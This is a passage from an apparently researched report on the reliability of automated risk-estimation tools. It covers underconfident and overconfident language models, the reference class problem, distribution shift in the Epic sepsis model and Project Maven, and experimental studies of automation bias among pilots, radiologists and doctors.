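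Some models are underconfident. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents forecast the football tournament, and their favourites won more often than the agents' probabilities implied. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident, but 5 of the 15 models in that study scored worse than someone would by guessing at random among four answers and reporting 25 per cent confidence.

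Overconfidence can also be extreme when the task is very hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its average estimate was 62 per cent, but it settled 10 per cent of the problems. Its estimates still ranked the problems fairly well (AUC 0.71), so a mathematician could have used them to decide which to try first.

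A model's name, size or release date gives little indication of whether its confidence will be reliable on a new task. The task's difficulty seems to be the best guide, and predicting which child will be hurt is very difficult. Recalibration could help, but it needs a record of outcomes for the same task, and no such record is publicly known for casualty estimates.

### One person, many risks

A more basic objection to stating a probability for one person is that the same person belongs to many groups with different rates of harm. Grove and Meehl conceded part of this objection, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The table gives invented figures for how many people per 100 will have a heart attack. The four basic groups are the same size.

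| | Non-smokers | Smokers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 50 and over | 11 | 23 | 17 |
| All ages | 6 | 14 | 10 |

A 40-year-old smoker has a risk of 3 per cent according to a tool that records only age, 14 per cent according to one that records only smoking, and 5 per cent according to one that records both. All three tools are perfectly calibrated. Doctors who prescribe a drug at a risk of 8 per cent or above would give it to this smoker only if they used the second tool.

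Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid methods often give the same patient very different risks, and that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members. Stern raises the possibility that an individual patient has no true risk value, although doctors tend to attribute the disagreement to statistical noise around one.

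The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. That is sensible up to a point, and it favours the 5 per cent estimate for the smoker. But his doctor could also record his blood pressure, his diet and his father's age at death, and each addition leaves fewer people to compare him with. Different developers will stop adding details at different points, and no stopping point is obviously right.

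Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much reasonable developers' risk estimates for the same person could differ. They estimated the risk of cancer for 100 women with ovarian tumours, using six facts about each, such as her age and the size of the tumour. They varied the type of model, the way of measuring some of the facts and the hospital that supplied the training data. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 estimates for every woman.

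When only the sample varied, large samples nearly removed the disagreement. With 10,000 training patients, the middle 95 per cent of a woman's estimates spanned 4 percentage points on average. When everything varied, they spanned 39 points, and for one woman 99. Yet the models ranked the patients very well as a group, with an average AUC of at least 0.92. (The large training sets were synthetic, and a careful developer might reject some of the 594 combinations. On the other hand, the researchers never varied which six facts they used, and they think they have probably understated the problem.)

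Each tumour was already malignant or benign, so in one sense each woman's true risk was 0 or 1, and the spread of estimates reflected information the models lacked.

Barreñada and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that such models are useless. A rule for deciding whom to refer for specialist surgery can improve results across all patients even if no patient has a single true risk, and two rules can do equally well overall while disagreeing about a particular woman. This is a good argument about how much harm a hospital prevents in total, but it is less useful to the woman herself. At a threshold of 10 per cent, an average of 11 per cent of the models contradicted the majority about whether to operate, even with the larger training sets, and she will normally see the output of only one model. Her doctor could instead tell her that about 12 in 100 women with the same six findings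 turned out to have cancer, and that other reasonable models give figures from 4 to 30.

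## When conditions differ from those a tool was built on

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only while new cases resemble those used to calibrate it. Every AUC and calibration figure has the same limit, though less explicitly, because it describes performance on particular people in a particular place and period. The argument's second premise, that estimates stay accurate in use, therefore depends on how much conditions change and how soon anyone notices.

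Distribution shift is a difference between the data a tool was built on and the cases it is now used for. It can arise when an organisation starts using the tool in a new place, or when conditions change where the tool is already in use.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *X* be the signs a tool uses, such as a patient's age and temperature, and let *Y* be whether the harm happens. P(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of harm given the signs. P(*X* | *Y*) is how common the signs are among people who come to harm and among those who don't.

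If only the mix of cases changes, P(*X*) changes but P(*Y* | *X*) doesn't. A hospital that opens a ward for the elderly sees more 80-year-olds, but each is in as much danger as an 80-year-old with the same symptoms was before. A tool that gave every patient the right probability would stay calibrated. Real tools tend to be most accurate for the kinds of people who were common in their training data, so their estimates for patients in the new ward may be worse.

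If only the base rate changes, P(*Y*) changes but P(*X* | *Y*) stays the same. In an epidemic, more people have the disease, but it causes fever just as often as before. A feverish patient is now more likely to have the disease, so a tool built before the epidemic gives probabilities that are too low.

The same signs can also come to imply a different risk of harm for reasons other than a change in the base rate. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before there was a vaccine. Once most patients were vaccinated, the model would greatly overestimate their risk of dying.

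A wrong record is a separate problem. If a clerk files one patient's blood test under another's name, the estimate for that patient may be worthless even if the formula is perfect. The same goes for a target file that still shows a military building where there is now a school, as reportedly happened before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Somebody has to check the record against the facts, because retraining does not fix a wrong record and one bad entry among thousands barely changes the statistics a monitoring team would watch.

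### Correcting for a new base rate

A change in the base rate is the easiest shift to correct. Suppose a tool is calibrated at a hospital where 10 per cent of patients suffer harm, and it estimates one patient's risk at 30 per cent. At a second hospital, where only 2 per cent suffer harm, the tool also gives 30 per cent for a patient with the same signs, but the correct figure is about 7 per cent.

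The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

1. At the first hospital, the odds before anyone looks at the signs are 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9.
2. The patient's odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 3/7, so the signs have multiplied the odds by (3/7) / (1/9) ≈ 3.86.
3. At the second hospital, the starting odds are 0.02 / 0.98 = 1/49.
4. Multiplying these by 3.86 gives odds of about 0.079, which is a probability of 0.079 / 1.079 ≈ 7.3 per cent.

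In general, if the base rate was π and is now π′,

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

A hospital that treats patients whose risk is 10 per cent or more would treat this patient needlessly if it took the 30 per cent score at face value. It could either correct every score or raise its threshold to 38 per cent, the uncorrected score that now corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. The ranking of patients stays the same either way.

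The fourth step takes the factor of 3.86 from one hospital and applies it to the other, which is valid only if P(*X* | *Y*) is the same in both. The factor measures how much more common these signs are among patients who come to harm than among those who don't. Suppose instead that the second hospital sees less harm because its patients are younger, and that age is one of the signs. Then the tool's estimate already accounts for the difference, so 30 per cent is right, and "correcting" it to 7 per cent would leave a patient in danger without treatment.

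Both explanations produce the same 2 per cent, so the hospital has to know why its rate is lower. As a rough guide, the correction works better for tools that use symptoms of a harm already under way, such as a fever, than for tools that use its causes, such as age or smoking.

### How hospitals change

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts the causes of dataset shift in hospitals into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Its supplement collects real cases.

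A tool's accuracy can depend on technical details that doctors would not expect to matter. A program for detecting hip fractures had learned to rely on which model of scanner took the X-ray, and it did much worse when researchers compared patients scanned on similar equipment. Another program, which predicted deaths in intensive care, suddenly became less accurate when the hospital changed its record-keeping software, because the new software stored the same measurements slightly differently.

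Moving a tool to a different population can harm its performance just as much. A model for predicting the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at the university hospital where researchers built it and 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients.

Changes in behaviour are harder to predict. When the American government introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis almost tripled at once and the reported death rate among these patients fell, presumably because the meaning of the diagnosis had changed rather than the patients themselves. In England, a formula for predicting heart disease became miscalibrated over time, probably because more people were taking statins.

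Some tools also depend on what doctors do. One study found that for up to 86 per cent of laboratory tests, the time at which a doctor ordered the test was more useful to a predictive model than the result. An unusual test ordered in the middle of the night is a sign that a doctor is worried. If the hospital starts ordering that test for everyone on arrival, the order no longer indicates worry, and patients' risk scores may rise even though nobody is sicker.

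### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case is a tool for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which offers a program that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version using data from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool.

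*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and at the hospital's alert threshold the tool missed 1,709 of them, or 67 per cent. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis, so a doctor who answered just the first alert for each patient would examine about eight people to find one case. A doctor who answered every alert, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, would examine patients 109 times for each case found.

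Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that hospitals are supposed to tune the tool before using it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes the company as saying the tool would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

The point about the threshold is weak. A higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67 per cent of cases the tool already missed, and the AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument, because they had sepsis, the tool flagged them, and doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly. That is one such patient for every 38 flagged, which might be worthwhile if each check takes a few minutes. But nobody knows how many of the 183 would have got antibiotics sooner,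 or how long staff would keep answering alerts that are usually false.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how the two sides defined sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Much of the gap therefore comes from a poor proxy outcome rather than distribution shift. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because it used a different definition of onset.

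A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the tool did no better than a coin toss when given only data recorded before any treatment or tests. It seems to have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

The tool performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Conditions also shifted in April 2020, when COVID-19 filled the wards with feverish patients who did not have the bacterial sepsis hospitals were looking for. Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

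*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been right, but the study did not measure accuracy.

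Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which is a real improvement on the first version's worst fault.

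But a given score still meant different things in different places. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. Staff would also have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred in the following 12 hours.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy at the nine hospitals of another health system without showing anyone the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. For predictions eight hours ahead, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A change in the mix of cases can affect discrimination in this way. Almost everyone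 in intensive care is very ill, so patients differ less in ways that any tool could detect.

Hospitals that skip the local training may do worse. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version at three Boston-area hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Its AUC was 0.86 when judged by one score per stay, but 0.62 when judged hour by hour, which is closer to how a nurse sees the alerts. At the hourly level, it gave 24 false alerts for every true one. The locally trained copy that Dutta and colleagues tested reached 0.84 on a similar measure, though the two teams calculated it differently.

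By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first. None of the three studies of the second version measured whether fewer patients died.

### Maven outside the desert

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to recognise objects such as tanks and aircraft in images from drones and satellites. Its accuracy was about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, Air Force Times reported in March 2026. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's article, adds that the training images came disproportionately from deserts and that the system did worse in other environments.

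Unfamiliar images explain only part of the drop in bad weather, since fog also hides tanks from people. Neither account reports how well the analysts did in the same conditions, so it would be unfair to compare the tool's 30 per cent with their 84 per cent.

These figures are also old. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones, and the software has presumably improved. The figures also cover only target recognition, which is one part of what people now call Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* separates that work from the Maven Smart System, the platform that commanders use. Recognition accuracy also depends heavily on the test. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after its combat trials began.

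A change in conditions is more dangerous when a tool's stated confidence does not fall along with its accuracy. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged.

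### Noticing that something has changed

The performance of many tools declines less sharply than this. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, the model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis and wrongly flag seven more of the 89 without it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a tool used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration. The second premise can therefore hold for years, but someone has to keep checking it.

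Comparing predictions with outcomes is the obvious check, but it is slow when the harm is rare or takes a long time to appear. Suppose a child welfare tool predicts serious injury for 2 per cent of children on average, and a change in conditions raises the true rate to 3 per cent. The agency using it would need outcomes for about 1,700 children to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If it screens 100 children a month and waits two years for each outcome, it would have enough outcomes about three and a half years after the change. If the rates were 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, it would need outcomes for about 18,000 children, or 15 years of cases.

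*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes another problem, also seen in the heart-attack example. When a doctor saves a patient after a correct warning, the warning counts as a false alarm.

It is quicker to watch for changes that can be detected before outcomes are known. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Without needing to know who had died, they tested whether the model's outputs for patients from the most recent 14 days differed from its outputs for earlier patients by more than chance would produce. The method detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, and earlier shifts when a hospital changed how often it ordered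 two blood tests.

This kind of monitoring can miss changes that make the estimates wrong. If a new vaccine halves the death rate but patients arrive with the same signs as before, the model's outputs will look the same and the test will not detect a problem, although every estimate will be about twice what it should be. The test can also flag a change in the mix of cases that doesn't make the estimates less accurate. Staff who see the patients can sometimes do better, as Michigan's nurses did within four weeks of the hospital's first COVID-19 patient, and Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for staff to report problems.

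### What to do about it

The easiest precaution is to test a tool locally before anyone relies on it, by running it with its output hidden from users, as Dutta and colleagues did. A large health system can do this, but a small hospital may have neither the analysts nor enough cases, and an army cannot do it for a city where it has never fought.

Retraining on recent cases is the usual remedy when conditions change. In Toronto, updating the model whenever monitoring detected a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule, and better than not updating it during the pandemic. The best version was updated on data from the previous 60 days. Training for longer made the model lose older patterns or fit the new cases too closely. Deaths on a general medical ward are common enough for 60 days of data to be informative, but a county would record very few serious injuries to children in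 that time. Retraining can also lock in harm the tool itself has caused, as with the patients who lost their radiotherapy.

A tool can also withhold an estimate. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that uses conformal prediction to mark unfamiliar patients as indeterminate. This prevents some false alarms and shows the doctor when she must judge a case herself. However, it leaves her without the model's help in the most unusual cases, and it doesn't address patients who look familiar but whose signs now mean something else.

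### Would broader training solve it?

The Toronto study partly supports a reply developers can make, that these faults are limited to small tools and that a model trained on many more places would cover almost all conditions. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But community hospitals did slightly better still with a model first trained only on community hospitals, and adding more community hospital data made the model steadily worse for academic hospitals.

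Finlayson and colleagues cite programs that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The programs were trained on pooled images from several hospitals but still failed at hospitals with different rates of the disease. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81 per cent were less accurate on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC.

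None of this work tested large general-purpose models, which learn from far more varied material. The best sign in their favour is the emergency-department study described earlier, in which o1 diagnosed patients more accurately than two senior physicians, although OpenAI had not built it for that hospital. Broad training probably helps with an unusual mix of cases, because fewer of them differ from what the model was trained on.

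It is much less likely to help with the other two kinds of shift. An average base rate from a thousand hospitals will be wrong for most of them, and the correction from 30 to 7 per cent needed a number that only the second hospital could supply. None of the records a developer had gathered by 2019, however many there were, described a patient with COVID-19. One advantage of a general model is that staff can tell it in words that a vaccine has arrived or that harm is rare in their town. They would have to test on their own cases whether it then adjusts its estimate by the right amount, and if harm is rare in their town, they will have few cases to use.

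## What automation bias is and what experiments show

When a doctor sees that a sepsis score makes no sense for her patient, she can ignore it. The fourth premise of the argument for harm estimates is that people are good at following an estimate when it is the better guide and ignoring it when it isn't. The best-known reason to doubt this is automation bias, which means giving a tool's output more weight than the available evidence warrants and so repeating the tool's errors.

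The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s by studying how pilots and students used cockpit computers. They described two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a call screener makes a commission error if she sends an investigator because of a high score, even though the file shows that the score is based on another family's records. She makes an omission error if she skips the page that mentions a broken arm because no warning appeared.

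### The flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, which appears to cover the same experiment, gives more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

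Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave correct advice on 88, stayed silent on six and gave wrong advice on six. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. (The last figure for the unaided group's six wrong-advice events is what remains when the other two are subtracted from the total.)

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct advice | 83.0 | 71.9 |
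| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with wrong advice | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, whereas students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, however, they did better than the unaided students. According to the published paper's abstract, the unaided students outperformed the others, which is true of the events on which the aid failed.

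If the aided students had kept their advantage on the 88 events and matched the unaided students on the other twelve, they would have scored about 95. Their errors on those twelve events therefore removed more than half of what they could have gained from the aid. A student who followed the aid's advice every time would have scored 88, almost exactly what the aided students achieved.

The value of a five-point gain depends on which events the aid gets wrong. The experiment counted every event equally, but an aid that helps with 11 routine events and causes a pilot to miss an engine fire is not worth using.

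Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would confirm a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not justify this. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so users' own accounts of whether they checked may be unreliable.

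### When following a tool is reasonable

In the simulator, the gauges were always right, so participants had no good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted them. Most decisions about harm have no equally reliable source to check against. Suppose a person would get 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, a tool would get 100 wrong, and their errors are independent.

| Person's own answer | Tool's answer | Cases | If she keeps her answer | If she follows the tool |
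|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | Right | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Wrong | Wrong |

If she always follows the tool, she halves her errors from 200 to 100. But she would have got 80 of those 100 cases right by herself. Anyone who looked only at those 80 cases would probably accuse her of automation bias.

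That would be unfair if she could not tell these cases from the others. She and the tool disagree 260 times, and the tool is right in 180 of those disagreements. If she knows only that they disagree, she should follow the tool, because doing so avoids 180 errors she would have made alone and introduces only 80 new ones.

Suppose that in 60 of the 260 disagreements she has clear evidence for her own answer, such as a recent medical report, and that she is right in 50 of them. She should overrule the tool in those 60 cases and follow it in the other 200. She would then make 10 errors in the first group and 30 in the second, plus the 20 in which both are wrong, for a total of 60. If she follows the tool every time, she makes 100. Only the extra 40 errors are due to automation bias, because she would make 60 even if she overruled the tool whenever she had clear evidence.

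Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, likewise include conflicting evidence in the definition. They count evidence as available if someone with the expertise the job requires could, with suitable effort, recognise that it contradicts the tool. Evidence in a database that nobody has time to open doesn't count. An analyst whose employer allows only a few seconds per case may approve many wrong recommendations without being biased, because the fault lies with the employer.

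The right amount of checking depends on how much harm an error would do. A person who forms no opinion of her own won't notice when she disagrees with the tool, so she would have to check all 1,000 cases to find its 100 errors. If each check takes five minutes and always reveals the truth, she spends 50 minutes per error found. That is very little time before an air strike or the removal of a child, but it may be too much before a reminder call about a court date.

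Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the user never looks at the conflicting evidence, from a strong form, in which she looks at it and follows the tool anyway. They consider the objection that a user in the strong case may be unsure of herself and sensibly trust a tool that has served her well. They reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy but isn't confident. The tool rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the tool's training data contained few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's, but defers to it because it is usually accurate.

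The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the tool in this case. Without one, his uncertainty would be a good reason to defer to the tool. Jovchevski and colleagues also treat each correct judgement that an expert abandons for a tool's wrong answer as a sign of excessive trust. This is less convincing, because even a sensible user of the tool in the table would abandon some correct judgements.

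### Complacency and anchoring

A related failure is complacency, in which people watch an automated system less closely than they would watch the same process under manual control, particularly when other tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone does not eliminate it. Complacency overlaps with automation bias because it can also cause omission errors. But a radiologist with nothing else to do who studies an image and then accepts a wrong recommendation shows automation bias without complacency.

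Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate. The number need not come from a machine, or even be relevant. When it comes from a tool, researchers often measure its pull by the weight of advice:

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a doctor first puts a risk at 20 per cent, sees a tool's estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure.

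A weight above 0 is not a bias in itself. Suppose the doctor's and the tool's errors are independent and average out to zero, with typical sizes σ₁ for the doctor and σ₂ for the tool. The weight that makes her final estimates most accurate is

*w* = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

If a person and an AI tool are equally accurate, she should move halfway from her own estimate to the tool's. If her typical error is 10 percentage points and the tool's is 5, she should move 80 per cent of the way, since 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8. People usually move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Someone who moves 50 per cent of the way may therefore be influenced more than usual, but still less than she should be.

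### Why people follow wrong advice

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort. Skitka tested this by removing the effort. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. Each student chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, with different figures for how often each was right. The students usually chose the more reliable source, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. A second study, about a car, also found no preference on average.

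Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and dismissing what they showed. The results fit this explanation, although a written question is very different from a simulator in which the student also has to control a joystick. The explanation suggests that where conflicting evidence appears on a screen may matter as much as what the user believes about the tool.

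Another explanation is that people overestimate computers. The best evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Participants saw another player's past choices, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Of those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated when they received no advice. When they received advice to cooperate and believed it came from an AI, 44 per cent did. The same advice had no significant effect when they believed it came from a human expert.

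Overrating the tool can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the flight simulator underrated theirs. They thought its instructions were right 82 per cent of the time, but the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate did make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59), although following it did improve their accuracy over all 100 events.

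People may also feel that the tool shares responsibility for the decision. People make less effort in groups than alone, and Skitka suggests that they can treat a computer as another group member. Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. The students reported this feeling afterwards, though, so some may have been making excuses.

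Other evidence about responsibility is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create this feeling by making some pilots accountable, it had no significant effect. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs who shared responsibility for monitoring the same instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone.

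### Measuring reliance before and after advice

If a radiologist and a tool give the same wrong answer, an observer can't tell whether she followed the tool or made the same mistake independently. Recent experiments therefore usually ask participants for a judgement, show them the advice and then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this method.

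Over-reliance, on this approach, means changing a right answer to match wrong advice. Under-reliance means rejecting a tool's advice when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. Researchers usually report the opposite of each, as two success rates:

- *A*, the share of cases in which the person switched to the tool's right answer, out of all those in which she was wrong at first and the tool was right.
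- *S*, the share of cases in which she kept her own right answer, out of all those in which she was right at first and the tool was wrong.

For the 1,000 cases in the table, her total errors are

180(1 − *A*) + 80(1 − *S*) + 20.

Suppose she accepts half of the corrections she needs and resists three quarters of the wrong advice, so *A* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.75. She makes 90 + 20 + 20 = 130 errors, fewer than the 200 she would make alone but more than the 100 she would make by always following the tool. If a study reported only her over-reliance, her result would look good because she resists most of the wrong advice. To make fewer errors than she would by always following the tool, while still resisting three quarters of the wrong advice, she would have to accept more than two thirds of the corrections.

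Ten of the studies in the review used an older definition of over-reliance, which includes every final answer that agrees with wrong advice. If a tool gives wrong advice in 100 cases, a person who always follows it over-relies in all 100 under this definition, but in only 80 under the newer one if she was already wrong in the other 20.

Changing an answer after seeing the AI's output can also be a good use of the tool, even if it looks like deference. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their ratings of mammograms. Sometimes they trusted the AI more than themselves, but about as often it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and they judged the image again with better information.

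The two-step method may understate automation bias outside the laboratory. Participants give their own answer before they see the automated advice, so they have already thought about the case and may be reluctant to change their minds. A call screener can see the score before she has formed a view. The method is also poorly suited to studying omission errors, because participants are asked to judge every case and so know where to look. Finally, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, so their results may not apply to professionals.

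### Doctors with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

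| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The differences are very large, and experience reduced the effect without removing it. But the study had no readings without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. The researchers also chose the errors themselves instead of using a real AI system, whose errors might be easier or harder to notice.

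*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI, but had only nine readers. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

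Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because they give reasons for their answers. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had received AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Those who saw only correct advice scored about 85 per cent, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73 per cent. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 23 percentage points.

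The trial shows that trained doctors can be misled, but it had no group without ChatGPT, so the doctors who saw errors might still have scored higher than they would have alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

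### Errors that nobody planted

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system and studied the errors it actually made. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, while seeing the system's estimate. One kind of genetic test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells to be reliable, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

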